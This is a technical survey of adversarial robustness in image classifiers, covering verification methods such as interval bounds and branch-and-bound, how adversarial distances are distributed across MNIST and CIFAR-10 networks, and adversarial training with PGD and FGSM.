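The encoding needs a lower and an upper bound for every ReLU's input. Interval bound propagation is the way to get them that takes the least computation. It finds the lowest possible weighted sum by taking the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. It does this layer by layer, starting from the box. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive within the box, the ReLU is stable and needs no whole-number variable.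 Tjeng and colleagues studied one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs that was trained with a provable bound on its loss. At a budget of 0.1, only about 312 of its ReLUs per image were possibly unstable.

Intervals are cheap because they ignore how values depend on each other, and this also makes them loose. Suppose a network with two pixels has the hidden units

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0),

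and the margin 0.5 − h₁ − h₂. At the grey picture (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.5. Within a budget ε, each difference lies between −2ε and 2ε, so the intervals allow both units to reach 2ε and the margin to fall to 0.5 − 4ε. This proves safety only for budgets below 0.125. In reality the two units can't both be active, the margin never falls below 0.5 − 2ε, and the distance is 0.25.

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by treating the two states of a unit as separate cases. If h₁ is active, then x₁ is larger than x₂, so h₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5 − 2ε. If h₁ is inactive, only h₂ can lower the margin, and the bound is the same. One split therefore extends the proof to every budget below 0.25. In general, as in the pseudocode of *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the search goes like this:

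1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, the image is safe at this budget.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and make two subproblems, one for each state.
3. Bound each subproblem, discard those with a positive bound, and split the rest again.
4. Stop when no subproblems remain, which proves safety, or when one of them yields a real adversarial example.

Better bounds mean fewer splits. Letting the variable a take any value from 0 to 1 turns the mixed-integer program into an ordinary linear one, which is much faster to solve. This gives the exact answer without a split in the two-pixel example, but the bound can be much looser for larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances for small MNIST networks and compared them with the bounds that several methods gave without splitting. In ℓ∞, the best of these bounds was less than half the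 true distance.

### What "complete" means, and why the problem is hard

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example within the distance being tested or proves that none exists. An incomplete verifier, such as interval propagation alone, can fail to reach an answer however long it runs. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some images undecided, but raising the limit lets it decide more of them.

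Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, a result usually credited to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early complete verifier. One forward pass is enough to check a proposed example, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

Verification is hard because ReLUs can encode logic. Given a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", let one pixel stand for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" is 1 − C. If s is the sum of a clause's three terms, then 1 − max(1 − s, 0) reaches its highest value, 1, only when s is at least 1. Pixels can also take values between 0 and 1, so each pixel x gets a penalty of x − max(2x − 1, 0), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let the network add up the clause values, subtract the penalties, and change its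 label when the total equals the number of clauses. An all-grey picture then has an adversarial example within a budget of 0.5 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does this.

This is the worst case. In practice, verification time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs at a budget of 0.1. One had about 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds on average, while the other had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

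### Searching for the critical ε

A proof of robustness at one budget also holds at every smaller budget, and an adversarial example at one budget is also allowed at every larger one. Binary search can therefore find the critical ε in a few verifier runs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses such a search for transformers.

A solver can also minimise the distance directly, as Tjeng and colleagues did, but this can be harder than checking whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance. In *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021), direct minimisation in ℓ1 was manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks. Bosman and colleagues chose to repeat the fixed-distance check instead because it also works with any verifier.

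They searched a grid of 200 budgets, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, on 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks. Verifier runs take an unpredictable amount of time, so instead of waiting for one answer they ran several budgets in parallel. With two runs, the first pair splits the grid into thirds, at about 0.133 and 0.267. Whichever run finishes first decides what happens next:

- An adversarial example at 0.133 rules out every larger budget as safe, so the search cancels the run at 0.267.
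- A proof at 0.267 makes every smaller budget safe, so the search cancels the run at 0.133.
- A proof at 0.133 leaves 0.267 undecided. That run continues, and a new one starts in the middle of the remaining range.
- An adversarial example at 0.267 likewise leaves 0.133 undecided, and a new run starts below 0.267.

Ideally, the search ends with two neighbouring budgets. For example, if the verifier proves an image safe at 0.059 and finds an adversarial example at 0.061, the recorded critical ε is 0.059 and the verification gap is 0.002, the smallest possible on this grid.

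Each run was limited to one hour of processor time, and runs that time out widen the gap. Suppose the runs at 0.061 and 0.063 both time out and the next adversarial example is at 0.065. The recorded critical ε is still 0.059, a valid lower bound, but the gap is now 0.006 and the true distance could be anywhere inside it. Time-outs widened the gap for 61 of 2,301 combinations of image and network, or 2.6%. The share was much higher for adversarially trained networks.

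The table shows the average cost per image on the training images.

| Runs in parallel | Runs per image | Processor time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 16 | 22.5 | 4.3 hours | 1.6 hours |

Searches with two verifier runs in parallel needed the fewest runs in total. In theory, 11 runs are always enough if at most one answer per image is missing, but real searches often had more missing answers. Searches with eight runs in parallel finished soonest but used more than twice the processor time. Every setting gave the same critical ε values.

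All 12 networks together took about 8,100 hours of processor time, with two in parallel. DeepFool took about a tenth of a second to compute each upper bound.

### Checking attacks against proved minima

Knowing the true distance for some images shows how much attacks overestimate it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made an early check of this kind in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used two versions of a small network with 24 units in each hidden layer, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, and tried to get each version to give 10 MNIST images each of their 9 wrong labels. For each combination of network, image and label, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, then used Reluplex in a binary search below the attack's distance until the remaining interval was shorter than 0.001.

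Only 189 of the 360 searches finished. The table covers those.

| Network and norm | Finished | Mean attack distance | Mean proved minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

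The last column averages the improvements from individual searches, so it differs from the ratio of the two means. Excluding the row with only six results, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. That is good for a method with no guarantee, but in many individual cases the minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. In those cases, gradient descent had moved towards a more distant part of the boundary. A small first step towards the true minimum corrected this, while random first steps hardly helped.

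The finished searches may not be typical. On the ordinary network in ℓ∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the searches that finished but 0.063 for all 90 searches, so the proofs mostly cover the closer adversarial examples.

Tjeng and colleagues similarly checked PGD with fixed budgets. On an MNIST network trained for a budget of 0.4, PGD estimated robust accuracy at 60.8%, while the exact figure was 51.0%. On a network with the same architecture trained for 0.1 and tested at that budget, the figures were 95.9% and 95.6%. The images PGD missed were mostly those whose distance was just below the budget. PGD succeeds only if following the gradient from its random starting point leads to an adversarial example, and fewer starting points probably do so when adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the box.

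### Why budgets near the true distance are hardest

Verification is also harder when the budget is close to the true distance. If the budget is well below that distance, the lowest margin in the box is large enough that even a loose bound can prove safety. If it is well above, there are many adversarial examples and an attack soon finds one. If it is just below, no adversarial example exists, but the lowest margin is so close to zero that only a tight bound can prove it. In the two-pixel example, the lowest margin at a budget of 0.24 is 0.02, so any bound that is loose by more than 0.02 fails and the verifier has to split further.

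Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested this on 31 small ReLU problems. They computed the exact distance for each problem and set the budget at between 50% and more than 99.9% of it, so every problem was known to be safe. With ten minutes each, five leading verifiers proved only 19 to 27 of the 31. The networks also varied in size, so closeness to the boundary may not explain every failure.

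A second test isolates the effect better. Troxell and colleagues took networks that use powers instead of ReLUs and placed each image 0.02 from a known point on the boundary. They then varied only how far short of that point the budget stopped. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all five problems when the budget stopped 0.005 short, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001, with five minutes for each. (For these networks the safe label rests on a numerical search for other parts of the boundary inside the box, which is weaker than an exact computation.)

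Rounding also becomes a problem this close to the boundary. At 99.9% of the exact distance, several verifiers returned adversarial examples that cannot exist. Checking the returned picture with enough precision easily catches this mistake. False proofs are worse, and Troxell and colleagues also found a bug in a popular verifier that made it report some unsafe problems as safe, which its developers have since fixed. A computed critical ε can therefore be wrong if the verifier has bugs or rounding errors.

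### How far verifiers scale

A network's size alone is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the solver hit its time limit on only 0.31% of images. But that network had been trained in a way that made it easy to verify, and its clean accuracy was 27%. Troxell and colleagues report that verifiers can now handle networks with millions of parameters. All five verifiers in their study solved all 50 problems on deep convolutional networks built so that each layer shrinks any change to the image.

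Ordinary benchmarks are much harder. On a standard set of 90 problems with fully connected MNIST networks, the five verifiers each solved between 35 and 47. On 30 problems with convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR images, they each solved between 3 and 20. The verifiers had six minutes per problem and no graphics processors, which put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it can use them.

Even with more time and better hardware, verifiers can fail to finish. Bosman and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on graphics processors, allowing an hour per run, to verify two ordinarily trained convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. For about a fifth of the test images, no run finished at any budget. They conclude that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, so the distances for those networks still come from attacks.

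### Statistical estimates are not proofs

CLEVER, a method from 2018, avoids most of this computation by estimating the distance from samples. Like Hein and Andriushchenko's lower bound, its estimate depends on how steeply the gap between two scores can change near the image. CLEVER measures this slope at random points around the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate its maximum rather than prove a limit on it.

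CLEVER gives a lower bound only if its estimated slope is at least as large as the true maximum. Sampling can't establish that, so the method doesn't provide formal guarantees, although Bosman and colleagues describe it as a way to do so. If the steepest region fills a millionth of the box, 50,000 random points miss it about 95% of the time, and the sample may contain no sign of it. CLEVER can then give a distance that is too large, which a correct proof never does.

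Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. It comes with a guarantee, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) classes as a probabilistic certificate, separate from the deterministic ones that verifiers give. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it gives no lower bound on the original network's adversarial distance.

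## How distances vary across inputs in ordinarily trained networks

The same network can be easier to fool on one image than on another. Bosman and colleagues measured this variation in the 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks from the previous section, all fully connected. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and for each network kept only the images it classified correctly. They then used their verifier search to find a critical ε for each remaining network-image pair. Distances below are in ℓ∞, except in the comparison with random noise at the end, which uses ℓ2.

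Five of the 12 networks show the range of results.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean critical ε, training images | Mean critical ε, test images | Smallest critical ε, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 99.6% | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| relu_9_200 | 95.6% | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 |
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.003 |
| nn | 75.7% | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.001 |

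Even the highest mean distance is below 0.1, the smaller of the two budgets commonly used for MNIST. Clean accuracy does not predict the distances well. The most accurate network, net, has a much lower mean than relu_4_1024, which makes many more mistakes, but net_256x4 has both high accuracy and long distances.

### The log-normal distribution

Bosman and colleagues found that the distances in most of these networks roughly follow a log-normal distribution. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the logarithm of the distance has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of images with a distance of at most ε is

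F(ε) = Φ((ln ε − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The median distance is e^μ. A log-normal quantity is always positive and has a long tail on the right, because its spread is even in ratios rather than in differences. As many images lie above twice the median as below half of it.

For example, the distances of relu_9_200 on training images have a mean m of 0.072 and a standard deviation s of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values has

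σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) ≈ 0.246 and μ = ln m − σ²/2 ≈ −2.754,

so σ is about 0.496 and the median is about 0.064. At a budget of 0.04, (ln 0.04 + 2.754)/0.496 is about −0.94, and Φ(−0.94) is about 0.174. An attacker with that budget can therefore fool the network on 17.4% of the images it classifies correctly, and the other 82.6% are safe. The network classified 95 of the 100 training images correctly, so its robust accuracy at 0.04 is about 0.826 × 95% ≈ 78.5%.

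### How strong the evidence for this shape is

Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the distances follow a log-normal distribution. The test finds the largest gap, over all budgets, between the share of images with a distance up to that budget and the share a log-normal distribution predicts. At the 5% significance level, it rejects the log-normal distribution if this gap is larger than about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of images. The test did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. The exception, net_256x4, isn't a strong counterexample, because if all 12 networks were exactly log-normal and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one rejection.

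But passing the test with about 100 images is weak evidence. The threshold at that sample size is 0.136, and the log-normal curve for relu_9_200 differs by at most about 0.10 from a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation, so a sample from either distribution could easily pass the test for the other.

The test was probably also too lenient. An appendix to the study plots log-normal curves fitted to the same 100 images, and Bosman and colleagues describe no correction for this. A curve fitted to a sample lies closer to that sample than a curve chosen in advance, so the threshold should be lower. Lilliefors's version of the test, which corrects for the fitting, has a threshold of about 0.09 for 100 images.

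For five of the networks, Bosman and colleagues measured another 400 training images. The new distances did not differ significantly from the first 100, but they failed the log-normal test. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples, especially when the data are discrete. Their search recorded distances in steps of 0.002, and for relu_9_200 about 3% of the images would fall within the most crowded step. Rounding could therefore create a gap of up to 0.03 between the data and the log-normal curve, and the test rejects gaps above 0.068 for 400 images. Rounding makes rejection more likely but doesn't fully explain it, so the log-normal curve is probably a good approximation rather than the exact shape.

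The approximation may not extend far beyond these networks. Two ordinarily trained convolutional networks for MNIST failed the test, as did two fully connected networks for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. However, time-outs and memory errors widened the verification gap for 25% to 78% of the test images in these four networks, and this could have changed the shape of the distribution of recorded distances.

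*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification* (J. Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that distances in some MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks seemed to follow a normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues see their own result as contradicting this, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues based their finding on approximate distances from an incomplete verifier, which can be too short by different amounts for different images. Distances can't be negative, so they can't follow a normal distribution exactly. A normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation would put 3% of the distances below zero for relu_9_200 and 9% for nn.

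The choice of distribution matters most for the least robust images. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose summarising a network by its margin, the budget at which a small share (such as 5%) of its correctly classified images fails. For relu_9_200, the margin is 0.028 under the log-normal distribution but only about 0.010 under the normal one. If the log-normal assumption holds, it saves a lot of computation, because fewer images are needed. Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, compared with at least 200 when they assumed no distribution.

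Bosman and colleagues do not settle what causes the shape, but they note that gradients in ordinarily trained networks are also close to log-normal. The two could be connected through the rule for linear classifiers, in which the distance is a gap between scores divided by a slope. The logarithm of the distance is then the logarithm of the gap minus the logarithm of the slope, so the distance is log-normal if both logarithms are normal and independent.

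### Training images and test images

The distances on training and test images did not differ significantly for any of the 12 networks. This matters because a network's boundary could in principle be far from its training images but close to new ones. There may still be a small difference, since the mean was lower on test images for ten networks, equal for two and higher for none. But the distances for all the networks were measured on the same 200 images, so the test images may have been slightly harder.

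In a larger study, *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured distances for three of the networks on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, with 100 of each digit in each set. Training and test distances differed significantly for net but not for relu_4_1024 or net_256x4.

### Why one budget can mislead

The ranking of the networks net and relu_4_1024 depends on the perturbation budget. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that stay safe, first for about 100 training images and then for the larger study.

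| Budget | net, about 100 images | relu_4_1024, about 100 images | net, larger study | relu_4_1024, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% | 93% | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.04 | 49% | 66% | 40.4% | 71.9% |

The network net looks at least as robust as relu_4_1024 at a budget of 0.012, which is common in verification research, but is much less robust at 0.04. The distances for net are bunched together, so few images fail at a tiny budget but many fail at slightly larger ones. The distances for relu_4_1024 are more spread out, with a few very fragile images and many robust ones.

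The larger study also shows how uncertain estimates from small samples can be. The lead of net at 0.012 shrank from seven percentage points to less than one, while the lead of relu_4_1024 at 0.04 grew from 17 points to more than 31.

### Is an image fragile in itself?

If some images were fragile by nature, the same images would have short distances in every network. Bosman and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation. For each pair of networks, they took the images that both classified correctly, ranked them by distance in each network, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

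The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. One network's ranking therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in another's on training images and 15% on test images. Some images tend to be more fragile than others across networks, but an image's rank depends more on the network.

Correlations also varied a lot between pairs of networks. The highest on training images was 0.82, between two six-layer networks, relu_6_100 and relu_6_200. The lowest was 0.18, between net and relu_4_1024. The same pair's correlation was 0.13 on test images, hardly distinguishable from zero with fewer than 100 images. Networks with similar architectures tended to have higher correlations, but all the networks were trained in similar ways, so other training methods might give a different pattern.

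Most pairs of networks agreed less on test images than on training images. For relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, the correlation was 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes different networks similarly robust on the images they all learned from, but allows their robustness to differ more on other images.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. This can happen even if the two networks have different adversarial distances, because the altered image can be just past one network's boundary and far past the other's. Bosman and colleagues also found that adversarial examples for the same image often made different networks predict different wrong digits.

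### Differences between digits

Some of the variation between images comes from their class. In the larger study, Bosman and colleagues compared the distances for one digit with those for another, covering all 45 pairs of digits in each network. On test images, 36 pairs differed significantly for relu_4_1024, 33 for net and 38 for net_256x4, when about two would be expected by chance. The overall distribution therefore combines ten different ones, and its shape can depend on how many images of each digit are in the sample. This is another reason not to expect an exact log-normal curve.

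The fragile digits differed between networks. One network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit, so a network with a better overall curve may still do worse on the class that matters most in a particular use.

The study also measured how far an image must move to receive one particular wrong label. An image of a 9 has nine such distances, one for each other digit, and its adversarial distance is the smallest of them. Using 100 training and 100 test images of the digit 9, Bosman and colleagues found that these distances differed significantly between most target digits. For the network called net, the distances to the label "6" appeared to form three separate clusters, which they could not yet explain. Targeted distances are useful when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, mistaking a 130 km/h speed limit for a stop sign is more dangerous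 than mistaking it for a 120 km/h limit.

### Differences between training runs

Networks can differ even if they have the same architecture and training data. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small convolutional MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, then tried to prove the first 100 test images safe at several budgets, with five minutes for each proof.

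| Budget | Average share proved safe | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so it was almost no use for predicting these differences. However, the 28.9-point spread may reflect only small differences in distance, because raising or lowering the budget by just 0.001 changes the average share by about 30 points. Networks whose curves are slightly shifted relative to each other can therefore have very different shares at a budget of 0.007.

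The shares also depend on how easy each network is to verify. Le and Cao count an image as a failure whether the verifier finds an adversarial example or runs out of time, and they don't report the two separately. Time-outs may explain much of the result. The two ordinarily trained convolutional networks that Bosman and colleagues tested on MNIST had mean proved distances of about 0.13, nearly 20 times the budget at which half of the proofs failed in Le and Cao's experiment. The experiment therefore shows large differences in provable robustness but is weaker evidence about adversarial distances.

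On MNIST, seeds that led to more proofs on the first 50 images also tended to lead to more on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, where the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 depending on the budget. Those networks differed less from each other, with standard deviations of 4.9 to 11.8 points, so the choice of 50 images could affect their order more.

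Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on improving provable robustness. Each paper's largest improvement was between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Some of those gains could be luck, but most of the papers study specially trained networks, whose results may vary less between random seeds than those of ordinary networks.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Distances tend to be much shorter on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In three ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks tested by Bosman and colleagues, the smallest perturbation budgets with a known adversarial example averaged 0.004 to 0.010. These are upper bounds on the distances, but are well below the lower bounds for the 12 MNIST networks, which averaged 0.027 to 0.068 on test images. The verifier returned no result for 19% to 30% of the CIFAR-10 images, and those may have longer distances.

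The difference could come from the images or from the task, since recognising a digit may be easier than recognising a cat. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two by blending the datasets. They enlarged MNIST images to the size of CIFAR-10 images and averaged each digit with a photograph, pixel by pixel. They then trained some networks to name the digit in the blend and others to name the object, using 20 networks with different starting weights for each task and architecture.

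They scored each network by the area under its accuracy curve for budgets from 0 to 0.3, divided by 0.3 times its clean accuracy. With a perfect attack, the score would equal the mean distance of the correctly classified images, counting any distance above 0.3 as 0.3, divided by 0.3. The table gives the average scores at the end of training.

| Architecture | MNIST | Blend, digit task | Blend, object task | CIFAR-10 |
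|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ResNet50 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On the same kind of blended picture, networks that classified digits scored about three to seven times as high as networks that classified objects, so the task matters a lot even when the pictures are alike. This is probably because digits consist of strong strokes, while the features that separate a cat from a dog are often faint. The closest images from different classes are also much farther apart in MNIST than in CIFAR-10, which is consistent with this explanation.

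Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the pictures matter as well, because the MNIST scores are about twice those for digits in the blend. But averaging a digit with a photograph halves the digit's contrast. For a linear classifier that ignores the photograph, this halves every distance, so the lower contrast alone could explain the difference.

The scores are probably too high, because the attack was weak. It took a single step that moved every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. A stronger attack would lower the scores, and could lower some more than others. The verifier results don't have this problem and also show shorter distances on CIFAR-10, but they can't show whether the difference comes from the task or the images.

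### Adversarial distance and random noise

Random noise usually has to be many times larger than the adversarial distance to cause an error. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked each image and recorded the ℓ2 size of the smallest change that caused an error. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each image, up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size. For three datasets they trained networks to separate two classes at a time, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes.

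The table gives the share of attackable test images on which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Values per image | Noise up to 2 times the attack | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
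| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The main reason is that an image has many values. In the first section's two-pixel linear classifier, the white picture is an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary. Ignoring the box constraint, a random change of length 2 crosses the boundary if it points within 60 degrees of the shortest path, which happens one time in three. With n values, the random change is spread over n perpendicular directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. A random change of length δ typically moves the image about δ/√n in that direction. √n is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image.

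Sutton and colleagues prove a limit for a flat boundary at distance ε. If the noise is uniformly random within a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

On CIFAR-10, noise 10 times the adversarial distance succeeds about once in ten million tries. To succeed once in 2,000 tries, the noise would have to be about 17 times the distance on CIFAR-10 and 118 times on ImageNet.

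By this calculation, 2,000 tries with noise 10 times the distance should succeed on fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they succeeded on about 41%. Real boundaries curve, so noise can reach them in more than one direction. The attack may also have overestimated the distances, because it measured the smallest successful change along a single direction. If the true distance were half as long, the noise would be 20 times the distance. Each try would then have about a 0.3% chance of crossing a flat boundary, and 2,000 tries would give several successes.

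The same geometry shows how a classifier can be accurate even though nearly every image is close to its boundary. Sutton and colleagues consider two classes whose images are random points in two balls of radius 1. The centres are 0.1 apart, and the boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. In two or three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely, and the classifier would be wrong almost half the time. But in 10,000 dimensions, nearly all the points in a ball are within a few hundredths of its centre along any one direction. The centre is 0.05 from the boundary, so fewer than two points in a million are on the wrong side, and almost every point is less than 0.1 from the boundary.

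In this model, nearly all the distances are about 0.05, but for relu_9_200 the standard deviation is more than half the mean. High dimension can therefore explain why small adversarial changes exist even though random noise rarely produces them, but the large variation in distance from image to image must come from the images and the network.

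## How adversarial training and adversarial fine-tuning work

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's loss small on the training images. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

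min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, (x, y) is a training image with its correct label, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change within the budget that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem.

If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half under every allowed change, so the image's adversarial distance is greater than ε. But finding the exact maximum is about as hard as verifying the network, so the trainer runs an attack instead. The attack may miss the worst change, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the distance is greater than ε.

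### One training step with PGD

Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack, starting from a random change to each image. For each small batch of images, the trainer first runs PGD to find changes within the budget that raise the loss on each image. The trainer then computes the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

The CIFAR-10 attack used seven steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The MNIST attack used 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.

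Each weight update treats the altered images as fixed, even though the worst alteration depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found a true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds, because ReLUs make the loss non-differentiable at some points and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found similar final losses, which suggests that one run is usually about as good as another. The loss on attacked images also fell steadily during training.

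Their MNIST network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. Small networks that could learn MNIST by ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

Training against seven-step PGD requires eight gradient computations per weight update, seven for the attack and one for the update itself, so it should take about eight times as long as ordinary training. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a network on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.26 hours, and fine-tuning against seven-step PGD took 13.5 hours, about six times as long.

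### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

A cheaper version replaces PGD's repeated small steps with one large step. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

followed by clipping the pixels to their legitimate range. Each weight update now needs two gradient computations instead of eight.

For a linear classifier without a box constraint, this single step is exactly the worst allowed change. The two-pixel classifier from the first section has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. With a budget of 0.1, the step lowers both pixels of the white picture by 0.1. This lowers the score by 0.7, the most that any allowed change can.

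When a network is curved, one large step can pass over inputs that it misclassifies. Suppose an image's margin after a fraction t of the full step is 1 − 8t(1 − t). The slope at the start is −8, so a linear forecast puts the margin at −7 after the full step. The actual margin there is 1 and the label is correct, but halfway through the step the margin is −1 and the label is wrong. Training only on full steps would never correct that error, whereas PGD with smaller steps would find it.

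In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named a failure in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training "catastrophic overfitting". They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
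| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, since the two networks with no robustness have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table. Testing with the single-step attack wouldn't reveal it either. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the cause as gradient masking, which means the network's gradient is no longer a useful direction for an attack.

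Wong and colleagues suggest that the training examples are too restricted. Without a random start, the step raises or lowers each pixel value by exactly ε or leaves it unchanged, so the network never trains on changes in between. A random start adds these intermediate changes. A step of 16/255 is twice the budget, so it pushes every change back to ε in one direction or the other, and the failure returns.

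To check that the remaining robustness was real, they also ran an exact verifier on small MNIST networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, robust accuracy was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Their CIFAR-10 networks were too large to verify.

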